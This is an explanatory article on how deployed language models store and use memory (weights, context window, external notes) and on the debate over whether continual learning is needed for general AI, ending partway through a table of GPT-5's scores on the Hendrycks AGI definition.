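# Persistent writable memory and working capacity as limits on general AI capability

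## What kinds of memory does a deployed AI system have?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on these models, as are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out longer tasks with little supervision. A model gains a great deal of knowledge during training, which happens before release, but by default, using the model doesn't add to that knowledge. Even if a user corrects the same mistake every day for a month, the model itself does not change.

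Some researchers and forecasters think this is the main obstacle between present systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full intellectual range of an educated adult. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news site, traces the recent argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagrees, and expects that scaling up present systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The debate is difficult partly because "memory" can mean several different things within one of these systems, and people on each side often have different ones in mind.

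### One fact, from Monday to Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday an accountant tells an AI assistant that a client, Hartley Ltd, wants its invoices as PDFs with the purchase order number in the subject line. She then asks for an invoice, and the assistant gets the format right.

Software first splits her sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In this field, "learning" normally means a change in the weights. Once the model is in service, the computer reads the weights but does not change them.

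Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, and its layers have two main parts. One is attention, through which each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token *i*, with vector $x_i$, the layer computes a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. For the token it is now working on, *t*, it also computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$. The output for *t* is a weighted mix of the values:

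$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. When the assistant reaches the subject line of the invoice, the query matches the keys from "purchase order number", and information from the accountant's sentence helps determine the next word. The layer's other part, the feedforward network, uses additional fixed weights to transform each token's vector separately. Researchers usually treat it as storing much of the knowledge from training.

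So all the information the system has from the accountant's sentence is in those keys and values. The matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ are part of the weights, which the conversation doesn't change. During the conversation, the provider's hardware can store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with every token.

The context window is the set of tokens that attention can reach at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to a "working memory". Instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool results and the model's own text, including its intermediate reasoning, all take up room in it. A model's working space is what it can hold and use in the context window during one task.

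Even within a single conversation, a model's apparent memory comes partly from rereading the transcript. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's standard interface as "stateless" by default, meaning that the developer's software must send the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI tells developers much the same about its own text generation requests. When a user sends a tenth message, the model therefore works from a transcript of the earlier ones. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

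On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for another Hartley invoice. The model gives a reply *y* with probability $p(y \mid c; \theta)$, where *c* is the context and θ the weights. Tuesday's context doesn't include what she wrote on Monday, and θ hasn't changed, so the probability of each reply is exactly what it would have been if she had said nothing about Hartley on Monday. A hint might help a forgetful colleague remember the fact, but it can't help the model, which has no trace of it.

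The exception is when something outside the model saved the sentence. The software around a model, called the harness, can write "Hartley: PDF, PO number in subject line" to a file on Monday and paste that line into the context window on Tuesday. Notes, files and databases of this kind are external memory. The memory features of commercial assistants work this way. Transformer explains that Claude's memory feature, for example, keeps chat information in a separate database without changing the model's weights.

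### When providers do change the weights

In late 2026, the weights of deployed models are usually frozen, but there are exceptions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. Because the data is pooled, retraining shifts the model's general habits for everyone, and no step in the procedure stores one customer's preferences for that customer's benefit. The startup Trajectory comes closer to learning for individual customers. According to Inc. Russia, its platform takes an openly available model that a customer has chosen and automatically retrains it on feedback from that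 customer's work.

Moving individual memories from the context into the weights is still at the research stage. In October 2026, Google Research publicised a method in which a model would do this during a scheduled offline phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discusses it as a design that may or may not ship. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model edited its own weights, but every session started again from the original weights.

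### Four properties

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) uses "memory" to mean learning during deployment that lasts beyond a single session. That definition is sensible, but it groups things that can occur separately in practice. Four questions about any memory store help distinguish them.

Capacity is how much a memory can hold. Persistence is how long an item lasts, and in particular whether it survives the end of the session. Writability is whether the system can add or change items while in use, without further training by its developer. Integration is whether a stored item changes later thinking without anyone pointing to it.

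Integration is the least obvious of these and probably the most contested. Say the accountant asks on Tuesday whether the firm should switch to billing software that can't put custom text in an email's subject line. The right answer mentions Hartley, even though the accountant didn't. An employee who had absorbed the preference would probably think of it, but a search through saved notes for "billing software" might well miss it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar human ability, which is to attach a preference or correction to its setting and apply it "consistently and unprompted over time".

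Recall from external memory tends to be all-or-nothing. In the discussion under Herd's essay, the writer Gwern summarised users' tests of ChatGPT's memory feature in 2025. The assistant either had a fact from another session or lacked it completely, and it seemed to draw on only a few past sessions at a time. Gwern took this as a sign that the product was retrieving snippets of text, because a change to the weights should produce fuzzier recall.

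Putting a fact into the weights doesn't guarantee integration either. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small open models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is *cooled* below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the correct conclusion (no, the cold would melt it), while lenient grading also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. When training had repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they couldn't apply. Training on 24 varied examples per fact cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Under lenient grading, the original model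 scored 91% with the fact in its prompt and 4% without it. The models had 4 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the distinction between having a fact and being able to use it surely does.

| Store | Capacity | Persistence | Writability in use | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very large; a compressed form of much of the world's public text | Until the provider replaces the model | None by default | Strong for well-trained knowledge, uneven for facts added later |
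| Context window | Up to 1 million tokens in Anthropic's models | Until the session ends or the text drops out | Immediate | Strong while the fact is in the window, weaker as the window fills |
| External memory | Practically unlimited | Until someone deletes it | Immediate | Depends on the right note reaching the context window |
| Human long-term memory | Large, but hard to express in comparable units | Up to decades, with gradual fading | Continuous, though slow and lossy | Strong; memories surface without a deliberate search |

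The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the first two rows as two superhuman memories with no pathway between them. It equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, which would make a million tokens about 2,300 pages. It overstates how well models use the window by crediting them with perfect recall of its contents; Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. The point about the missing pathway still holds. External memory works around the gap by storing notes that persist and that anyone can edit, but each time a note is used, something must first select it and it must re-enter through the context window.

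### The comparison with amnesia

People who write about this often compare language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) liken a patient's memories from before the illness to what a model stored in training, and the patient's short window of the present to the model's context window. They also describe the model's inability to form lasting memories in terms of how often each part of a transformer updates. Attention adapts to every new token, which they treat as an infinite update frequency, while the feedforward weights have a frequency of zero after training. No part updates at the speeds in between, at which a healthy brain consolidates memories. In people, a fast process stabilises a new memory soon after learning, and a slower one replays and reorganises it during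 sleep.

Herd, who once studied dense amnesia, uses it to think about employment. Someone with the condition could do simple office work from written instructions. But nearly every job has subtleties, even data entry, and a supervisor would have to repeat "watch that these two fields aren't reversed" indefinitely. The usual remedy for AI agents is to write ever longer instructions, which Herd reports is maddening. He adds that such amnesia is very rare, and that most of the clinical literature was about two patients when he studied it. The comparison is therefore an aid to intuition, not evidence from the labour market.

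The comparison fails in several places, and not always in the model's favour. A model's context window can hold several books, and the model can learn a good deal within it. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it can often use that notation correctly for the rest of the session. A patient has to remember that the notebook exists, find the page and read it, whereas a harness can load the model's notes exactly as written before the session starts. But this restores only what was written down, so if nobody recorded why Hartley wants the purchase order number, the reason is lost.

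A patient with amnesia is better able to learn skills than a model with frozen weights and no notes. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that early studies of amnesia found people could still learn skills despite impaired recollection, and that later work traced memory for facts and events to one brain system and gradual habit learning to another. A patient who prepared invoices every day for a month could plausibly get quicker at it without remembering the practice, whereas the model would be no better by the end of the month.

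The causes also differ, since amnesia is an injury, whereas companies freeze weights partly by choice. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily corrupt it. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, another commenter on Herd's essay, pointed to the cost of tuning a model to one user. Such a model has to stay on particular machines, so the provider can no longer send that user's requests to whichever computer is idle. There is also a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material.

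### Learning in the window and learning in the weights

In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. The Hartley invoice on Monday was an example. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping the old. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines it in essentially this way. Weight-based continual learning does this by changing the weights.

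Papers differ on where to draw the boundary between working capacity and persistent memory. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) counts in-context learning as an efficient form of continual learning whose results vanish at the end of the session. *ForgetBench* (2026), a test of how models forget, separates the two more strictly. It starts from the psychologists Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 division between short-term and long-term memory, and classes long-context methods as short-term because they don't examine whether new knowledge can last in the weights. The stricter usage is safer for interpreting test results, because a high score on a million-token document is evidence of working capacity but doesn't show what the system will retain after the session.

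People also disagree about how deeply a model can learn from its context. The essay on a continual learning overhang suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, while changes to the weights could build new ones. It cites no experiment for this. If it is right, a longer context window and better notes would help a model recall facts like Hartley's preference but would help much less with learning an unfamiliar craft.

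### Three versions of the claim

By default, deployed models lack persistent writable memory, meaning a store that the system can change during use and that still affects its behaviour after the session ends. External notes can qualify, and so would weights that update during use. People make at least three different claims about how much this lack matters.

The mildest claim is that memory is a useful addition. Researchers can test this with a fairly simple experiment, running the same model on work that spans many sessions, with and without a lasting store, and checking whether the gain outweighs the resources needed to keep and search the store. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that such gains exist for some tasks.

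A stronger claim is that memory is necessary for general intelligence, which depends heavily on how general intelligence is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into ten abilities worth 10% each, including long-term memory storage, on which they gave GPT-5 a zero. A system that stores nothing can't score above 90% on that scale, so the claim is true by definition there. An empirical version would have to identify work that educated adults do but that no system without lasting memory could do, even with a huge context window. It would also need to specify what counts as memory. A single system with frozen weights and good notes that matched people across the full range of abilities would refute the claim if only weight-based learning counts, but would support it if notes count too.

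The strongest claim is that memory is the binding constraint today: the limit whose removal alone would raise overall capability most, given everything else as it stands. If *C* is overall capability, then each limit *i* has a gain

$$\Delta_i = C(\text{limit } i \text{ removed, the rest unchanged}) - C(\text{now})$$

and the binding constraint is the limit with the largest gain. One of the commenters on Herd's essay said something even stronger in 2025, that missing memory was probably the *only* blocker to AI that could slot into a remote worker's job.

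This is a comparative claim, so establishing it requires estimating the gain from better memory and comparing it with the gains from, say, better reasoning or fewer careless errors, preferably on the same model and tasks. Showing that memory helps, or even that it is necessary, isn't enough, because a system can lack something essential while a different shortage limits it more at present. How hard the limit is to remove is a separate question. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, he was talking about that difficulty, not about how much solving it would help.

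Nobody can yet remove the memory limit outright, but a tester can roughly simulate its removal by giving the assistant on Tuesday a perfect record of everything relevant from Monday, already selected and in view. If the assistant then gets the Hartley invoice right, memory was the problem on that task. If the format is correct but the tax is wrong, something else was the problem. The test is incomplete because a record supplies facts but may not supply whatever a person gains from a month of practice. The result can also change between models, as improvements elsewhere leave memory as the tighter limit or make it matter less.

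## Must an AI learn on the job to be generally intelligent?

A perfect record of Monday's conversation would fix the Hartley invoice, but it is much less clear that any record could replace a month of practice. Patel (2025) thinks that none could. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he describes spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He had them tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online, and draft essays with him a passage at a time. Language models ought to be good at short tasks like these, where the input and output are both text, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He was more bothered that the models didn't improve with practice, as a human editor would have.

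The argument he built on this has four steps:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Current language models can't do this. They may improve during a session, but the improvement disappears when the session ends.
3. Better prompts, written instructions and summaries of past sessions don't make up for it.
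4. So models can't do most whole jobs, even where they do many of the component tasks fairly well.

Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that even stalled systems could take over white-collar tasks, because companies could easily enough collect data on each one. People disagree mainly about steps 1 and 3, since step 2 mostly restates the fact that the weights stay fixed in use.

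### The saxophone example

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends a pupil away at her first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new pupil, who must play Charlie Parker from them without any practice. That pupil fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the next one, but nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. Each pupil represents a new session with the model, and the notes represent the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context.

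Patel strengthened the claim in August 2026, arguing in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that even an endless line of pupils, each leaving notes for the next, could never write a text that lets a beginner play well on the first try. Suppose a model with weights θ gives reply *y* to task *x* with probability $p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$, where *c* is the notes, and that practice would have changed the weights to θ′. The claim is that for some skills no *c* makes $p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$ as good as $p(y \mid x; \theta')$. Because the claim depends on the weights, it could be true of one model and false of its successor, which may get more out of the same notes.

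Written instructions alone can't teach someone to play the saxophone, but partly for reasons that don't apply to language models. A beginner has to train her lips, breath and fingers, which no text can do for her. A language model editing a transcript already knows how to edit, so it is more like a professional saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band. A note telling her that the drummer slows down in the second chorus would help her a lot. How far the example applies to office work depends on how much of a job is skill that takes practice and how much is knowledge of a particular workplace that can be written down. Patel considers software engineering unusually text-based and expects summaries to be more brittle in other fields.

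One of Patel's observations supports both sides. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for roughly the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its suggestions started to be good. So the model could already write in his style and lacked only information about it, which a small amount of text supplied. Patel complains that this understanding vanishes when the session ends, but he could paste the rewritten paragraph into the next session. If that worked, external memory would solve this part of his problem. It would still be unclear whether six months of such corrections would match what a human editor learns in that time.

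His example from coding is harder to answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts a long session by replacing it with a summary so that work can continue. Patel found that the agent would often then undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it. A comment in the code might have prevented this, but only if someone had realised in advance that the reason was worth writing down, whereas people can remember an experience without first deciding that it will matter.

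Companies can also give a model practice through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The saxophone objection doesn't apply here, because the weights change. Patel objects on practical grounds that someone would have to build a training environment for every part of an editor's job, whereas his human editors improved by noticing many small things themselves. He accepts that a smarter model might turn general feedback into its own practice problems, though he thinks this would be very hard.

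### How Patel's argument changed

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed to the firms that AI companies pay to build environments for teaching models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that building these environments is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

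Patel also discusses a possibility that the dilemma leaves out. Even a model that could learn Excel on the job might do better to learn it once in training, so that every copy doesn't have to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he argues that most jobs depend much more than people realise on skills specific to one company. He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses the point, because the training would have to fit the way one lab prepares its slides, and the next small task in that lab would need another training run.

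Unlike the saxophone argument, Patel's argument here is that teaching a model to spot macrophages wouldn't be worth the cost, though nobody at the dinner doubted that it could learn to. If a custom training run costs *F* and saves *v* each time the task comes up, it pays off only when the task comes up more than *F*/*v* times, and many of the small judgements in a working day don't come up that often. If this is the argument for step 3, cheaper and more automatic training would weaken that step even if models still learned in the same way.

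In the December essay, Patel also compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated and later models gradually improved, so he no longer expects runaway gains for the first company to make it work. He admits that general understanding, reasoning and learning from a few examples each looked like enough for AGI before models acquired them, and he expects something else to turn out to be missing once models can learn continually. Learning on the job may still be necessary, but these repeated failures to identify the last obstacle should lower confidence that it is the binding constraint.

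By June 2026, the main argument against Patel's view was based on longer context windows. He presents it himself in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that new employees take six months or more to become net productive. If those six months could fit in the context window, a model could learn a job without any change to its weights.

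Part of his reply is that the current approach is wasteful. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI lab's computing power goes to serving users, yet the lessons from that work do very little to improve the model. He likens the model to a genius graduate student who gets ever more classroom case studies but is never allowed an internship. This waste is a good reason for a company to want those lessons put into the weights, but it doesn't show that a model with six months of experience in its context would be bad at the job.

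Patel also argues that a growing key-value cache doesn't scale. If each token takes *b* bytes, one worker's history of *n* tokens takes *bn* bytes. Pooling the histories of *m* users takes *bmn* bytes, and with ordinary attention the model would have to search all of it for every new token. The weights stay the same size however much training goes into them. Patel is surely right that no company could pool the experience of millions of users in a cache. But an assistant to one accountant needs only her *n* tokens, and the 2025 argument was about that kind of worker. Whether one copy of a model can do one job from its context depends on how large *n* can get before the model becomes too slow, expensive or unreliable.

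According to the reply, compression helps a learner generalise, because a store too small to keep every case has to keep what the cases have in common. After 200 invoices, a cache holds all 200, while a smaller store might keep only a rule such as "clients with a purchasing department want the order number up front", which also helps with a new client. Patel's example of uncompressed memory is the rare savant who can recall random tables of numbers years later.

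That is plausible, but compression can't always be good, since the session summaries he complained about in 2025 are compression too. Both complaints hold only if training tends to keep the useful part of an experience and text summaries tend to lose it. Training doesn't always keep the useful part. The models trained on facts about the invented metal Zorvathine, for instance, could often repeat a fact they couldn't use.

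### Memory as a missing part

Steve Newman, a programmer, made a related argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. In Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, he describes a man whose cable box has broken and who is expecting a technician tomorrow afternoon. The man remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, so he decides to ask his wife to take the car to work. Nobody would search their memory for "parking" to fix a cable box. The fact comes up through a chain of associations, from the technician to the technician's car to the parking space.

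Newman thinks that attention gave language models a short-term version of this ability, because the network learns in training which earlier tokens matter for the next word. He wants the same for long-term memory, with retrieval built into the network and trained with the rest of it. He thinks this would be harder, partly because the network would have to pick a few relevant facts out of millions instead of thousands. It would also need a way to change or delete old entries. And if someone spends two years writing a novel, a choice about what to remember in the first month may not matter until the last, so the training feedback on that choice would come very late.

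Some of Newman's complaints no longer apply. He worried that a model couldn't delete finished items from a to-do list in a vector database, which stores text and retrieves it by similarity of meaning, but agents now routinely edit their own note files. Selecting the right memory is still a problem, and one of Newman's examples suggests that building memory into the network won't fully solve it. A Microsoft researcher showed a model monthly sales figures that were flat from October to February except for a rise in December, told it that the shop had run an advertisement early that month, and asked whether the advertisement was responsible. The model answered that it probably was. It didn't use information about Christmas shopping, even though that information was almost certainly in its weights, the most built-in memory a language model has.

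Herd is more concerned with episodic memory, the memory of particular events. People rely on it to organise large tasks, for example to keep track of which parts they have finished and which parts depend on others. It also saves effort, because an agent that has worked out a solution shouldn't have to repeat the reasoning. He suspects that some measurements of progress don't capture the problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had reported exponential growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete, but Herd points out that its tasks may in effect have needed little memory.

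In the comments, Herd called the lack of episodic memory the main reason language models have weaknesses that people don't. In his essay, though, he said the obstacle as of April 2025 was that agents were too incompetent to do much, including decide what to remember, without careful design for each task. These views are compatible, because a memory system is of little use to an agent that can't tell what is worth saving. Competence could therefore be the tighter limit at first, and memory later. Unlike Newman, Herd thought better memory would need no breakthroughs.

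*Position* (Park, 2026), a conference paper, makes the most detailed case from neuroscience. It calls explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus, the cornerstone for AGI. Explicit memory covers facts and events, and can form after a single experience. Implicit memory covers habits and skills, such as riding a bicycle, and builds up through repetition. Park argues that language models have only implicit memory, because their weights change gradually in response to errors over many examples, and a prompt triggers the next word much as a red light triggers a driver to brake.

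Park then specifies what an artificial explicit memory would have to do. It would convert each input into a sparse index *S*, a list of numbers that are nearly all zero. A matrix *A* records which entries of the index tend to be active together, and a table *P* links each entry back to its content. Given part of a memory as a cue, the system recovers the rest:

$$S^{\text{retrieved}} = \sigma(A\,S^{\text{partial}}), \qquad Y = P^{\top} S^{\text{retrieved}}$$

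Here σ keeps only the strongest entries, and *Y* is the recovered memory. The accountant's sentence on Monday might activate entries for Hartley, invoices and subject lines, and strengthen the links between them in *A*. On Tuesday, a question about software that can't edit subject lines would activate one of those entries, and *A* would bring back the others. The system would have to store these links after one exposure, and prediction error couldn't mainly drive the update, which rules out gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

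This is a fairly concrete proposal for how a preference could surface unprompted. The argument that AGI requires it is weaker. Park assigns logical reasoning to semantic memory, the part of explicit memory that holds general knowledge, and cites research on patients with hippocampal damage whose semantic memory remained intact. If so, an adult could lose the ability to store new events and still reason well. Park also writes that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible", which is hard to reconcile with how well the leading models now do mathematics. Park's explanation is that scale and optimisation have taken implicit learning far beyond what a brain could manage.

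That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because any success might come from broader training data. Park acknowledges this and suggests a fair test. Researchers could train a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, but no multiplication problems, then see whether it can multiply large numbers.

### Could a long enough record replace practice?

The best reply to step 3 is that Patel compares practice with short notes, when the alternative to practice may be a nearly complete record. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, suggests in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work, if text and audio are enough. Nobody would then need to guess which reasons for past optimisations would matter later, because the record would include the whole discussion.

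Epoch AI takes the objection about tacit knowledge seriously and suggests two possible responses. A model could use idle time to work through its recent experience and connect new information with old, so that it carries forward something better than a quick summary. Or it could keep a learned key-value cache, a set of numbers produced by training, which might hold things that are hard to put into words. Such a cache would make the distinction between context and weights less clear, because it would be trained while the model's ordinary weights stayed fixed. Epoch AI also notes that someone would first have to digitise the work. For example, a remark made in a corridor would be missing unless someone recorded it.

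A deeper objection is that more context may not help a model learn something really new. One way to think about in-context learning is as a choice among hypotheses *h* that the weights can already represent:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid x, c), \qquad p(h \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid x)$$

If the right hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, no amount of context can raise it. In the comments under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the essay's writer argues similarly that the true hypothesis lies far outside the available hypothesis space, however large the context.

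The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on what a trained model can represent. A model can plainly learn that a client wants PDFs and learn many company procedures. It can also write out intermediate reasoning, or write and run a program, to build up ideas it couldn't reach in one step. The objection is strongest for a new craft or scientific field, but Patel's podcast editing seems closer to the company procedures.

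### Must a machine learn as people do?

Nathan Lambert accepts much of Patel's description but denies that it matters. In his reply, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he objects to the goal of making language models more like people. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers took inspiration from birds, and likens the industry's current task to getting from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737. He writes that language models reason, though not as humans do, and he expects them to learn continually in a similarly non-human way. He also questions whether anyone should want a drop-in replacement for a human worker, since models could assist people instead.

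Lambert's reply exposes a gap between steps 1 and 4. Step 1 is about people, who read slowly and start a new job knowing little about the company, so they have to learn much of the job through practice. A model has already read more than anyone could in a lifetime and could go through a company's files in minutes, so it may need less practice to reach the same standard. To get to step 4, Patel must also assume that a machine would need whatever makes people useful at a job. The macrophage story is his best support for this assumption, because the quirks of one lab's slides probably don't appear in any text a model could have read.

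In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent works from approximations that it has to keep updating. This argument supports the premise without relying on a comparison with people. It seems right, but it doesn't settle where the updates go or how often they must happen. Cursor's regular retraining of its coding model would also count as updating.

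Step 1 needs better evidence than the debate has offered. Newman compares a new employee with someone who has equal career experience but has been a colleague for ten years. The new employee needs more explanation, and Newman attributes the whole difference to what the colleague remembers. But Patel's December essay quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes on skilled immigrants who fit into the economy immediately. Patel uses the quotation to argue that companies would adopt real AGI quickly. It also suggests that some people bring most of their value with them, though this may include a talent for learning fast. Data on how output changes with time in a job, among people with similar general experience, would help settle how much step 1 explains.

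Lambert's positive evidence is also thin. He reports that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him, but Gwern, commenting on Herd's essay, had noticed no clear large benefit. Lambert expects more powerful models to make such features seem magical, but Patel doesn't share this prediction about scaling.

### Necessary, but perhaps not difficult

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, citing "some evidence" that Anthropic had. His view is compatible with all four of Patel's steps. If he is right, the lack of learning would be a real but short-lived limit. Transformer gives no details of the evidence, so outsiders have little reason to change their views much because of his remark.

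Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that much remained unsolved. He wants a system that collects its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, works out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorbs new information without overwriting old memories. Amodei may have meant something less demanding. A company could sell a very useful assistant that remembers corrections and improves at its tasks but doesn't meet Liu's standard.

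### Where the definition matters

Steps 1 and 3 are empirical. Studies of human workers can test step 1. Step 3 needs experiments that compare models with good records against models that have practised, and the answer may change with each new model. Step 2 is mostly empirical but depends on what counts as learning. In a conversation that Lambert quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly, since the two sounded the same to him. If they are the same, models already learn on the job within a session but lack a way to keep what they learn.

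Whether an AI that can't do most whole jobs could still be AGI depends on the definition. Lambert says existing systems are already AGI, so as he uses the term, AGI can't require learning on the job. Park defines AGI as human-level ability to "learn, reason, and apply knowledge" across all cognitive tasks, which requires some kind of learning, though not specifically the hippocampal kind. Patel's December definition, a system that could completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs, is the most useful for settling the argument because observers could in principle check whether a model with fixed weights and excellent notes had done that.

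Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks that models stuck near 2025 levels without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. Patel rejects the claim that such models would be far more economically transformative than the internet. Step 4 assumes that jobs stay roughly as they are, but an employer could divide the work differently, giving models the tasks that require little knowledge of past work and leaving the rest to long-time employees.

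## How do AI systems score on memory tests designed for people?

Patel's test for AGI is whether AI can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which depends partly on how employers divide up work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues instead grade AI systems on abilities that psychologists measure in people. They say their score doesn't directly predict automation. But it includes separate marks for different kinds of memory, so readers can see how much of the gap between a model and an educated adult is in memory.

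The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. The theory groups dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items, into broad abilities, such as working memory. General intelligence, or *g*, sits above these because people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without consulting it.

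Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth ten points. They specify tasks for each ability rather than a fixed dataset, and graders use their own judgement, so two graders could reach different totals. A score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which most graduates could not do.

Three of the ten abilities concern memory: working memory (holding and manipulating information in active attention), long-term storage (taking in new information and keeping it), and long-term retrieval (recalling stored knowledge quickly and accurately). Retrieval includes knowledge from training, so a model that invents a fact about Napoleon loses marks for retrieval, even though the mistake is unrelated to forgetting earlier conversations.

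### The storage tests

There are nine storage tests. In one, the grader shows the system several named cartoon aliens, gives it "48 hours' worth of experiences", then shows it one of the aliens and asks for the name. Other tests use a 3,000-word story, a limerick that the system must repeat exactly, a circuit diagram that it must redraw, and a set of 10 to 20 words, at least 90% of which it must recall. Many adults would probably fail the word test after two days.

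Some tests check whether the system uses a fact without a reminder. For example, a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later asks for her body mass index. The system has to use the new weight.

Every storage test takes place in a new session so that the system can't reread the original material, and the grader must disable external tools such as internet search. The rule doesn't explicitly cover product memory features like ChatGPT's, but it probably excludes them, since they are a form of external memory. The score of zero also suggests that the graders either switched them off or gave them no credit.

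If notes are forbidden, a model with frozen weights has to score zero on retaining information between sessions, and a grader could assign that score without running the test. The score is correct, but it reflects how companies deploy these models and doesn't measure how well an assistant with notes remembers things in practice.

By a rough count, notes in a text file could hold the answers to tests worth six of the ten points: preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short passages and lists. The other four points involve faces, voices, films and diagrams, so the harness would also need to save images and sound. Six is an upper limit for text notes, because an assistant would still have to save the right things and use them at the right time.

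### Where GPT-5 loses its points

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
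| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
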